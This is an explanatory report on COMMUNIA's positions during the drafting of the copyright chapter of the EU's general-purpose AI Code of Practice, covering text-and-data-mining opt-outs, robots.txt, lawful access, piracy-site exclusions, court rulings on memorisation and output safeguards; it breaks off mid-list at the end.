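# COMMUNIA's comments on the copyright chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and on the training-data summary template

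## The law, the drafting process and COMMUNIA's starting position

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies can use to show they comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many products. One of its three chapters deals with copyright. Providers, the companies or groups that develop GPAI models and place them on the EU market, must use a separate form, the template, to summarise their training data for the public. Both texts date from July 2025. Independent experts, called the Chairs, drafted the Code, and the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers, wrote the template.

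COMMUNIA commented on both the Code's copyright chapter and the training-data summary template. In its September 2024 answers to the AI Office, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), it described itself as an international association with its seat in Brussels that aims to "foster, strengthen and enrich" the public domain, meaning works that copyright does not cover. It also wants to strengthen the rights of people who use and reuse culture and knowledge. Its members are civil society organisations, academics, activists and practitioners, and include Wikimedia Europe, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Internet Archive. It writes policy papers, takes part in law-making and supports strategic litigation. According to its 2025 annual report, it has had a structural grant from the charitable fund Arcadia since July 2022. In the negotiations, it sided with rightsholders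 on some points and with the AI industry on others, though it belongs to neither group.

### The legal provisions

Under EU copyright law, anyone who copies a work without permission needs a specific exception, because there is no general fair use defence like the American one. The exceptions relevant to AI training are in Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive). They cover text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

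Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, provided they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders cannot opt out. LIBER Europe, the research libraries' association, explains in *Copyright & Licensing* that they also cannot override the exception by contract or technical measures.

Article 4 lets anyone, including commercial AI developers, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose. But rightsholders can opt a work out of this exception under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving its use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

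The directive does not mention generative AI, which left room to dispute whether training counts as mining. Wolters Kluwer's *Protecting creatives or impeding progress?*, a blog post of February 2023, argued that it does, using the equation "ML = TDM" (machine learning equals text and data mining). COMMUNIA took the same view and pointed out that the Commission had confirmed it in reply to a parliamentary question. The AI Act then tied providers' duties to the Article 4 opt-out, which makes little sense unless Article 4 can cover training. Rightsholders never fully conceded the point, and their joint statement of March 2025 still referred to the TDM exceptions with the proviso "if they apply".

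Three provisions of the AI Act matter here:

- **Article 53(1)(c)** obliges providers to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- **Article 53(1)(d)** obliges them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following the AI Office's template. This is the public summary.
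- **Article 56** governs codes of practice. It gives the AI Office the task of encouraging them, set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the first one, and has the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether a code is adequate.

Under Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides for stakeholders, paraphrased the standard as "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed". The recital also directs the AI Office to take account of trade secrets, so each side could quote it in support. Open Future (2024), a think tank whose proposal for the template COMMUNIA cited in its answers, stressed the enforcement of rights, while companies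 could stress confidentiality and the point that the summary need not be technically detailed.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office began with a seven-week public consultation on both the Code and the template, which ended on 18 September 2024. It drew more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template. The two texts then went through separate processes.

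The AI Office appointed the Chairs for the Code and convened a plenary of stakeholders. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the plenary's launch on 30 September 2024, and four working groups began meeting in October. Working Group 1, in which COMMUNIA took part, covered copyright. Providers, the companies the Code addresses, also had their own workshop on 23 October.

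Meetings and a written survey followed each draft. COMMUNIA returned the survey forms on the first two drafts (COMMUNIA, 2024; COMMUNIA, 2025). In these forms, the AI Office asked participants to rate every measure on a four-step scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it close to its current form, and to propose changes. Both forms excluded the public summary of training data, which the AI Office discussed with the working group on 17 January 2025. The AI Office then received further comments from 111 stakeholders before it settled the template.

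Providers can decline to sign the Code, which is voluntary, but they must use the template. COMMUNIA observed in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that commitments in the Code could go only as far as providers were willing to sign, whereas the AI Office had the power to decide the template's contents.

The third draft was the last open to consultation, and the final version came more than two months after the statutory deadline. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders.

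| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2024 | COMMUNIA answers the AI Office's consultation |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code |
| 28 November 2024 | COMMUNIA's survey answers on the first draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 15 January 2025 | COMMUNIA's survey answers on the second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 28 March 2025 | Rightsholders' joint statement against the third draft |
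| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 24 July 2025 | Template for the public summary |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties under Article 53 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |

### Legal status and signatories

At the start of August 2025 the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). A signatory can cite its adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though signing creates no new law. The Commission focuses its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments.

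A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the Code (a "gap analysis"), and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider may also sign the Code but leave out one chapter, in which case it loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. Any signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

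These incentives were weak for the first year because the duties applied to new models but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The duties that the AI Office now enforces include the copyright policy and the public summary, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

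Most of the large Western developers signed the copyright chapter. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories:

- **From the larger companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **From smaller or more specialised developers:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

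The European Commission's list shrank from 28 companies in April 2026 to 21 by September. Eight companies were no longer on it, none of them a major model developer, and one had been added.

Meta and xAI are the more important absences from the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it holds back innovation and that Europe has taken "the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on copyright and transparency another way. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also not on the list of signatories.

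### COMMUNIA's position

COMMUNIA had worked out most of its view before the AI Act became law. In April 2023 it published *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*, which recommends keeping the TDM exceptions with their opt-out and requiring developers to disclose what they train on.

COMMUNIA's case for the exceptions starts from the vast number of rightsholders whose works are used to train generative models. Getting permission on that scale has always been difficult under copyright, and projects to digitise whole library collections had already run into the problem. Many works have no one actively managing their rights, so a developer would have no one to ask, and COMMUNIA argued that these works would be unusable if training required prior consent. An opt-out puts the burden on rightsholders instead. Works without an active owner remain available, while creators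 who care can refuse, or use the threat of refusal to negotiate a licence, alone or collectively. COMMUNIA therefore concluded that "permissionless use remains the default".

That conclusion depends on creators being able to use the opt-out. COMMUNIA reasoned that creators need to know whether and how developers use their works to make an informed choice about reserving their rights. Public disclosure would also let outsiders check whether developers respect those reservations. The paper called for disclosure in a "reasonable and proportionate manner", to avoid overburdening developers. COMMUNIA returned to the subject in October 2023, in a joint statement on transparency in the AI Act with Creative Commons (2023), the organisation behind the best-known open licences.

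COMMUNIA stated the paper's limits. It assumed that a trained model stores no copies of the works it was trained on, and its case for confining the copyright question to the training stage depends largely on that assumption. It granted that generative AI threatens creators' livelihoods and concentrates resources in a few companies, but held that copyright is not designed to solve all such problems. It deferred the question of model outputs.

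The association's fourth principle, that measures against infringement must not block lawful uses, comes instead from the dispute over Article 17 of the CDSM Directive, which makes content-sharing platforms liable for what their users upload. COMMUNIA concluded from that dispute, as it explained in September 2024, that automatic filters can identify a protected work but not the context in which someone uses it. They often stop legitimate quotations and parodies. COMMUNIA wanted the Code to guard against the same result in AI systems by protecting users' freedom of expression and right to information whenever a provider screens outputs.

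The four principles led COMMUNIA to side with rightsholders in calling for stronger opt-outs and fuller disclosure, and with providers in resisting controls on output.

### What the other parties wanted

Rightsholders wanted licensing to be the normal way to obtain training data. In January 2025 a coalition of press and other rightsholder organisations wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, saying that the Code should "foster a licensing market" for European works, according to News Media Europe's *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025). Their fullest protest came on 28 March 2025, after the third draft, in the *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), published by IMPALA, the independent music companies' association. The statement's 38 signatories represented authors, performers, journalists,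 publishers, film producers and record companies.

The coalition said that the draft contravened EU law and replaced firm duties with "reasonable efforts" and mere encouragement. It also accused the drafters of largely ignoring its comments on earlier versions, and wrote that having no Code would be better than having this one. It argued that providers should obtain authorisation before using protected works, and should owe the same duties wherever they train a model that they sell in the EU. It wanted a template detailed enough to support enforcement, and warned against using trade secrets to hide infringement.

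COMMUNIA agreed with much of the coalition's criticism of the third draft's opt-out and disclosure measures as inadequate. Their more fundamental disagreement was over use without permission, which the coalition considers a wrong to be prevented and COMMUNIA considers lawful by default until someone objects. COMMUNIA's argument based on unmanaged rights is strongest for the many ordinary web pages and amateur pictures that nobody licenses. It is weaker for commercial music, film and news, whose owners do manage their rights and dominated the coalition.

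Providers and their trade associations wanted obligations they could meet without exposing confidential business information, and that went no further than the text of the Act. CCIA Europe (2024), a technology industry association, complained that the second draft as a whole, not just its copyright section, would jeopardise companies' trade secrets and confidential information. It also called for more time to comment, saying the process could not produce a workable Code without it.

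The Chairs had to write a text that providers would sign and the Commission could accept as adequate. In their note to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chair and Vice-Chair for copyright described their section as measures for complying with Article 53(1)(c), and said they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in simpler and clearer form. COMMUNIA reports that in the meetings the Chair defended full commitments only where a technical solution was already in large-scale use.

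## How creators can opt out of AI training

The Chair had in mind robots.txt, a text file that website operators have used since the 1990s to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A crawler is a program that moves from page to page on the web and copies what it finds. Before copying anything from a site, a compliant crawler fetches the file from a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, and looks for rules under its own name. The file does not technically block crawlers, so it works only when a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification for robots.txt in 2022 under the name Robots Exclusion Protocol.

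A publisher who wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, but admit all others could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first two lines name GPTBot and close the whole site to it. The last two open the site to every other crawler.

COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its survey answers on the first draft, gives four reasons why this file makes a poor opt-out. Only the website's operator can edit it, so a photographer whose picture appears in an online magazine depends on the magazine to write the rule. It does little for music and film, which mostly reach the public through streaming services rather than open web pages. It cannot handle embedded media. Its rules apply only to addresses on one site, so they do not follow a picture or video that other sites copy.

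COMMUNIA's remaining objection is that the file in the example blocks only one company's crawler. To refuse AI training in general, the publisher needs an entry for every AI crawler, but often does not know which crawlers exist or what they are for. Blocking all crawlers with the asterisk would shut out search engines too.

The first draft of the Code contained a sub-measure headed "No effect on findability", which addressed the risk that opting out of AI training would make a site harder to find in search. COMMUNIA replied that one crawler can serve several purposes and that the boundary between search and AI is unclear. It preferred a signal that refuses training but permits search indexing. The final Code only encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that respecting an opt-out does not directly harm a site's indexing.

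### Opt-outs for websites and for individual works

Robots.txt is a location-based identifier, meaning that it attaches the opt-out to a web address. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) works mainly the same way, but its designers built it for Article 4(3). A publisher can use it to reserve a site or page against mining by anyone, without naming crawlers. A photographer whose work appears on a magazine's site still cannot set this opt-out, because the photographer does not control the server.

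Unit-based identifiers attach to the work or file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for embedding signed metadata in a file. Software calculates an International Standard Content Code (ISCC) from the content, so anyone with a copy can recalculate the code and look up the work. In its September 2024 submission, COMMUNIA said the right choice depends on how a rightsholder distributes works, and that unit-based identifiers better suit files that circulate on their own.

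The technology industry doubts that these identifiers can work at scale. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, objects that metadata in files can be altered, routinely gets lost, and cannot reliably show who owns a work. Lost metadata is a serious problem for C2PA but matters less for ISCC, because software can recalculate the ISCC code. However, the code is useful only alongside a database that records which works are off limits.

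COMMUNIA proposed a public registry of opt-outs. It also wanted stakeholders to agree on a small number of standard identifiers and on a vocabulary detailed enough for a rightsholder to refuse generative AI training without refusing every other kind of text and data mining. Private tools such as haveibeentrained.com already collected opt-outs, but no official register existed. Verifying ownership would still be difficult. COMMUNIA noted that there is no public repository of public-domain and openly licensed works, so a registry would have no simple way to detect opt-outs for works that anyone may use.

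### The dispute over "best efforts"

In all three drafts, signatories would have promised outright to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, but only to make "best efforts" to respect other opt-out signals. They would have had to try to respect those signals, but would not have broken the promise merely by failing.

| Version | Robots.txt | Other opt-out signals | Datasets from third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
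| First draft | Full commitment (4.1) | Best efforts (4.3) | Reasonable checks before signing a contract (3.2) |
| Second draft | Full commitment (2.6) | Best efforts (2.7) | Reasonable efforts to assess copyright compliance (2.3) |
| Third draft | Full commitment (I.2.3(1)(a)) | Best efforts, for qualifying protocols (I.2.3(1)(b)) | Reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt (I.2.4) |
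| Final Code | Full commitment (1.3(1)(a)) | Full commitment, for qualifying protocols (1.3(1)(b)) | No commitment |

COMMUNIA objected that the Code would entrench robots.txt, a tool with known defects, because providers would make a stronger commitment to follow it than to follow other opt-out signals. Even if a better signal appeared the next year, providers would still have a weaker commitment to follow that signal than robots.txt.

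The Chairs' argument for robots.txt changed somewhat between drafts. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* reports that, at the meeting on the second draft, the Chair argued that no other signal was used on such a large scale. By the third draft, the Chairs argued that the Code could require compliance only with signals based on an international standard, and that robots.txt was the only one available. COMMUNIA answered that the CDSM Directive requires only machine readability, and that the AI Act refers back to the directive.

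COMMUNIA had the better argument on the wording of the law, since Article 4(3) does not mention standards. But the Chairs had a practical point, because no company can promise in advance to obey every signal that anyone invents. COMMUNIA later moved closer to their position. In November 2024 it had asked for equal treatment of all "appropriate" machine-readable signals. In its answers on the second draft, *WG 1* (2025), it limited the request to standardised signals, accepted robots.txt as a sensible minimum for now, and suggested that the AI Office keep a current list of the standards that providers must respect.

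### What final Measure 1.3(1)(b) requires

The final Code drops the phrase "best efforts" and commits signatories "to identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols". COMMUNIA welcomed the change as a response to its calls. Its post refers to the provision as Measure I.2.3, the number used in the third draft, but it is Measure 1.3 in the final Code.

The stronger promise covers only protocols that qualify, and the European Commission's published text gives two ways to do so. A standardisation organisation, international or European, can adopt the protocol. Otherwise, the protocol must meet several conditions together:

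- It must be state of the art, which includes being technically implementable.
- Rightsholders must have adopted it widely, with consideration for different cultural sectors.
- Rightsholders, AI providers and others must have "generally agreed" on it in discussions at EU level.

Few existing opt-out signals clearly qualify. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) developed TDMRep, but W3C never made it a formal standard, so it needs general agreement to qualify. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted ISCC, but ISCC identifies a work and does not by itself express a reservation of rights. Even the IETF's status is open to argument, because EU standardisation law uses the similar term "international standardisation body" only for ISO and two other organisations.

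The Code does not define "generally agreed", and this condition gives providers considerable influence over which opt-out signals they must obey. If the phrase means something close to consensus, AI companies can keep a protocol off the list by continuing to object to it. COMMUNIA won equal commitment for signals that qualify, but in the short term robots.txt remained the only signal that signatories had clearly promised to obey.

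The Chairs also narrowed the robots.txt commitment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have committed signatories to following any later version of the IETF standard, but the final text commits them to a later version only if the IETF shows that AI providers and content providers can implement it.

A rightsholder whose opt-out signal does not qualify under the Code can still rely on copyright law. Measure 1.3(2) preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", so a provider could comply fully with the Code and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid opt-out.

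### What an opt-out changes

If a provider starts training a model in January and a novelist opts out in March, the rule in COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires the provider to remove every copy of the novel from its datasets and leave it out of later models. The provider may keep using the model it began in January without making it "unlearn" the novel.

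COMMUNIA's practical reason was that removing a work from a trained model is not technically feasible. Its legal reason was that all the copying relevant to copyright has already taken place by the time the model exists, which again depends on its assumption that models store no copies.

The rule also needs a cut-off date. COMMUNIA wanted providers to record when they started training each model, since later opt-outs would not affect that model, and to publish the date on release. In September 2024 it described publication as a duty, but by November it asked only that the Code encourage publication.

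Signatories to the final copyright chapter promise to respect opt-outs when they crawl, but make no promise about copies already in their datasets. If the provider had collected the novel before March, the chapter would not require it to delete the novel before training its next model.

### Whether models contain copies

A regional court in Munich has twice found copies inside AI models, in cases brought by GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters and composers. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reported that on 11 November 2025 the court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had unlawfully memorised song lyrics by nine German authors. The models hold the lyrics only as probability values, but the court considered that enough for a "reproduction in any form".

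OpenAI invoked the text and data mining (TDM) exception, but the Munich court found that a copy which stays in the finished model no longer serves any mining purpose, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. COMMUNIA member Open Future concludes in *GEMA v OpenAI* that developers may train under the exception if they make sure the model does not end up storing protected works.

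The second ruling, on 31 July 2026, concerned six compositions and the music generator Suno. GEMA gave the generator the lyrics, a style and a title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times until it produced the original melody. Suno argued that its model could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA only had to show that the model stored six works, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in the training data. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the song. Conventus Law (2026) reported these findings and noted that the judgment was not final.

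In this court's view, COMMUNIA's assumption therefore fails for works that a model has memorised. Those works fall outside the TDM exception whether or not anyone has opted out, so the provider cannot use a cut-off date as a defence. The assumption may well hold for a work that appeared once among billions of pages and barely affected the model's statistics. It is weakest for hit songs and other works that appear on many websites.

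The Suno court went further and said that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This reasoning threatens COMMUNIA's whole approach, because developers would need permission from the start and an opt-out would have no purpose.

Other courts and commentators disagree about what happens inside a model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) pointed out that the Suno decision contradicts an English ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the OpenAI judgment, argues that lawyers wrongly treat training as a single act. It divides training into at least five stages and says that ordinary copies are made in the first, when developers collect and prepare the data. COMMUNIA also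 placed the relevant copying at that stage.

The EU's Court of Justice could settle whether the TDM exception covers the training of language models, but may not do so soon. A Hungarian court asked it this question in *Like Company v Google*. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion does not bind the judges, recommended that they decline to answer. There was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

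In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Advocate General discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction. He also saw no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders, which favours letting the exception cover training. But if the judges follow his main advice, they will decide the case without ruling on either question.

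### Data that providers do not crawl themselves

From the third draft onwards, the Code's opt-out commitments apply only to data that a provider, or someone acting on its behalf, obtains by "crawling the World Wide Web". COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* called this a blind spot and gave Meta as an example. Meta had downloaded large collections of books, many of them pirated, through BitTorrent, which lets users exchange files directly with one another. The commitments would not apply to these downloads because BitTorrent is not web crawling.

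COMMUNIA admitted that the example was extreme, but its legal argument does not depend on it. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, however they acquire works. The harm that opt-outs address also comes from using a work in training, not from how it was collected. The Chairs kept the limit in the final Code.

Ready-made datasets created a similar problem, which the drafts addressed separately. The first draft required signatories to make reasonable copyright checks before contracting with a dataset supplier, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had handled opt-outs. COMMUNIA pointed out that this made little sense for open datasets, which anyone can download under a free licence without negotiating. It wanted model providers to check these datasets for opt-outs themselves. The second draft set different duties for private and publicly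 accessible datasets, which resolved COMMUNIA's concern.

The third draft required less. Signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had obeyed robots.txt, for example by looking at the supplier's website. They would not have to check individual works or other opt-out signals.

The Chairs deleted the remaining duties on third-party datasets from the final version. COMMUNIA reports that the Chair had told the last plenary session that every category of stakeholder had criticised them. Measure 1.3(2) now says only that copyright law still applies to content scraped by third parties. As a result, signatories promise to respect opt-outs when they crawl the web themselves, but not when they download the same pages in someone else's dataset.

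### The attempt to agree on a list

The Commission consulted on which protocols qualify from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It asked how feasible the existing protocols were and how many people used them. It planned to hold workshops and then publish a list, which it would update at least every two years, the law firm CMS reported. According to the official notice, reproduced in IE-Forum's *De Commissie start een consultatie over protocollen voor het voorbehouden van rechten*, signatories "and other providers" must respect the protocols, so the list could also matter for companies such as Meta that refused to sign. The planned list closely resembles the one COMMUNIA requested in January 2025.

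The consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?* (2026), a summary from CEPIC, the picture agencies' association. Participants disagreed again at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the second, as *Copyright & AI* recounts. That article argues that none of the seven is fit for purpose, and singles out as unworkable TDMRep and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) protocol, which attaches creators' statements to individual files.

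The article also argues that the Commission left AI developers underrepresented at the workshops by excluding technology trade associations. However, the Commission had by default invited the Code's signatories, which include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

CCIA prefers to develop opt-out standards through the IETF, which set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group's task was to write a common vocabulary for statements such as "no AI training" and to define ways of attaching them to content, including through robots.txt. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, took part, as it did in TDMRep and C2PA. If the group succeeds, a publisher could refuse a type of use without naming each crawler, which would solve the problem in the GPTBot example. A songwriter whose music is on someone else's platform would still need the platform to pass on the refusal.

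In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it remained committed to making opt-outs work in practice. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still found "no agreed standard" and said that crawlers did not respect even robots.txt. Creative Commons proposed a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, much as COMMUNIA had two years earlier. Creative Commons was preparing for a wider Commission consultation on copyright, open until 3 November 2026, which The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) described as a step towards possible future measures.

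## Lawful access to content and lawful uses of AI output

Besides respecting opt-outs, anyone who relies on the TDM exception must use "lawfully accessible" works. Under Measure 2.4 of the Code's second draft, signatories would have promised "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to make sure that their access to protected content was lawful. Rightsholders, AI companies and civil society groups all doubted, for different reasons, that this commitment matched the directive.

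COMMUNIA argued that the wording narrowed the exception. In its view, a developer can arguably meet the directive's condition simply by not using illegal means to reach a work, whereas Measure 2.4 added a duty to check. Suppose a crawler copies a short story that a fan has posted on an open web page without the author's permission. The crawler did not bypass any barrier, so on COMMUNIA's reading the story may well be lawfully accessible. Measure 2.4 could have obliged the developer to find out whether the fan had the right to post it, and to make the same check for millions of other pages. In its survey answers, COMMUNIA warned that this would raise compliance costs.

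Rightsholders complained that the measure would lower their protection. The directive makes lawful access a strict condition, so a developer without it cannot use the exception, even if it was careful. But a developer that made reasonable checks could copy a pirated book and still comply with Measure 2.4. Both complaints had merit, because the measure required an investigation that the directive does not mention, but excused the developer if the investigation failed to reveal unlawful access.

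COMMUNIA also denied that the AI Office could define "lawfully accessible". The term is an autonomous concept of EU law, so it has one meaning throughout the Union and the Court of Justice has the final say on it. The Court had not yet interpreted it. COMMUNIA considered that interpreting copyright law went beyond the AI Office's task of encouraging codes that help apply the AI Act. A compliance code needs some working idea of compliance, but companies and regulators might have come to treat the Code's version as the law before any court had examined it.

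In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Chairs replaced the "efforts" standard with a promise by signatories not to circumvent technological measures that restrict access to works, such as paywalls. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, which was close to its own reading of the directive.

Measure 1.2 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) retains this promise and extends it to measures against any unauthorised act, so it covers copy protection as well as barriers to access. The measure's heading returns to the directive's phrase "lawfully accessible", and a recital leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts.

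A signatory that copies the story from the fan's web page keeps its promise, but the copying may still be unlawful. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, takes the stricter view that "lawful access" excludes pirated and infringing copies. On that view, the story falls outside the exception even though the crawler circumvented nothing.

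In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission expected the Court of Justice to interpret Article 4 in *Like Company v Google*. Advocate General Szpunar has since advised the Court not to answer the questions on training in that case. Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), so the Court may have other opportunities to interpret Article 4.

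### Piracy sites

Many pirate sites have no paywall, so a promise not to circumvent paywalls does not keep crawlers away from them. The first draft separately encouraged signatories not to crawl websites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List, or on similar lists from public authorities where the signatories are established.

The Watch List names online services and physical marketplaces that stakeholders have reported to the Commission. COMMUNIA objected that no procedure exists to confirm the reports. The Commission's staff try to keep the information accurate, but they do not necessarily rely on court decisions, and the list contains no findings that anyone broke the law. It is a staff working document without legal effect, meant to press the named businesses to clean up their services. COMMUNIA considered it wrong to turn a collection of allegations into a list of sites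 for AI companies to avoid, and asked the Chairs to delete the reference to the Watch List and similar lists.

The Chairs deleted the reference to the Watch List in the second draft. Signatories would only take other official lists into account. The draft also narrowed the description of sites to avoid, which had to be "widely known" for offering infringing content "on a commercial scale" and have "no substantial legitimate uses". A video platform where some users upload films illegally but most post their own work would have stayed open to crawlers. COMMUNIA supported all these changes, but it also wanted signatories to publish the names of the sites they exclude.

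The final Code requires signatories to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the relevant bodies' lists of these websites. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy domains.

This largely meets COMMUNIA's objection to unproven allegations. It also brings back lists from public authorities, which COMMUNIA wanted removed in November 2024, and the Code sets no standard of proof for them. Rightsholders have a different reason to be dissatisfied, because the measure doesn't cover a new pirate site until a court or authority acts against it. The exception for sites with substantial legitimate uses is also gone, so an official finding against the video platform would be enough to exclude all of it, including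 the lawful videos.

### From similar output to infringing output

COMMUNIA's sharpest disagreement with rightsholders was over what AI systems produce. The Chairs rewrote the main output measure in every version.

| Version | What signatories would do | Strength of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (3.3) | Reduce the risk of infringing output in products built on their models, partly through contracts with other companies | "Reasonable" measures; small and medium-sized companies exempt |
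| Second draft (2.9) | Prevent overfitting that could lead to infringing output "identical or recognisably similar" to training works | Best efforts |
| Third draft | Limit memorisation that leads a model to produce infringing output repeatedly | Reasonable efforts |
| Final Code (1.4(1)(a)) | Use technical safeguards to prevent output that reproduces training content in an infringing manner | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards |

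The first draft relied on the difference between a model (the trained network) and a system (a product built on it, such as a chatbot or an image editor). It encouraged providers to supply their models only to companies that promised to prevent repeated output identical or "recognisably similar" to protected works. A start-up that built a greeting-card app on someone else's model would have had to control what its customers could generate.

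COMMUNIA expected companies to keep such a promise by installing filters that check users' requests or the system's answers and block any matches. Model providers and other civil society groups also opposed the measure. According to COMMUNIA's *Analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some participants pointed out that open-source projects often have no stable group of maintainers who could supervise later users. The Chairs removed the duty from the second draft.

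The drafters turned instead to overfitting, which happens when a model learns particular training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. Developers can reduce it during training, for example by removing duplicate copies of a work from the data. COMMUNIA accepted that such measures threaten users less than filters do, because they do not respond to what an individual user asks for. It still wanted the measure deleted, because the wording left unclear whether providers had to prevent only infringing output or any output similar to a protected work. Participants in the working group added that some models may need to overfit to work as intended. A model designed to quote texts accurately is a plausible example.

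The third draft replaced overfitting with memorisation. The two concepts are technically close, and COMMUNIA welcomed the change mainly because the new version no longer mentioned similarity. Under this version, a provider would have to act only where memorisation led to repeated infringement.

According to COMMUNIA, the Chair then reconsidered and told the last plenary session that memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. Four months after the final Code appeared, the Munich court in the OpenAI case treated memorised lyrics as copies, which gave the term legal significance.

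Measure 1.4 of the final Code concerns infringing reproduction of training content, so it does not cover output that merely resembles that content, as COMMUNIA had argued it should not. But the measure drops the third draft's requirement that the infringement be repeated, and it lets providers choose their safeguards. A provider could retrain its model or install the kind of output filter that COMMUNIA had opposed in the first draft.

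### When a similar output infringes copyright

COMMUNIA's objection to similarity as a standard rests on a legal test. In its January 2025 answers, it said that an output similar to a protected work infringes copyright only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Copyright law applies to the output. Imitating an artist's style, for instance, does not engage it, because copyright does not protect style.
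2. The output is not an independent creation that happens to resemble the work.
3. No exception covers the use, such as those for quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche.

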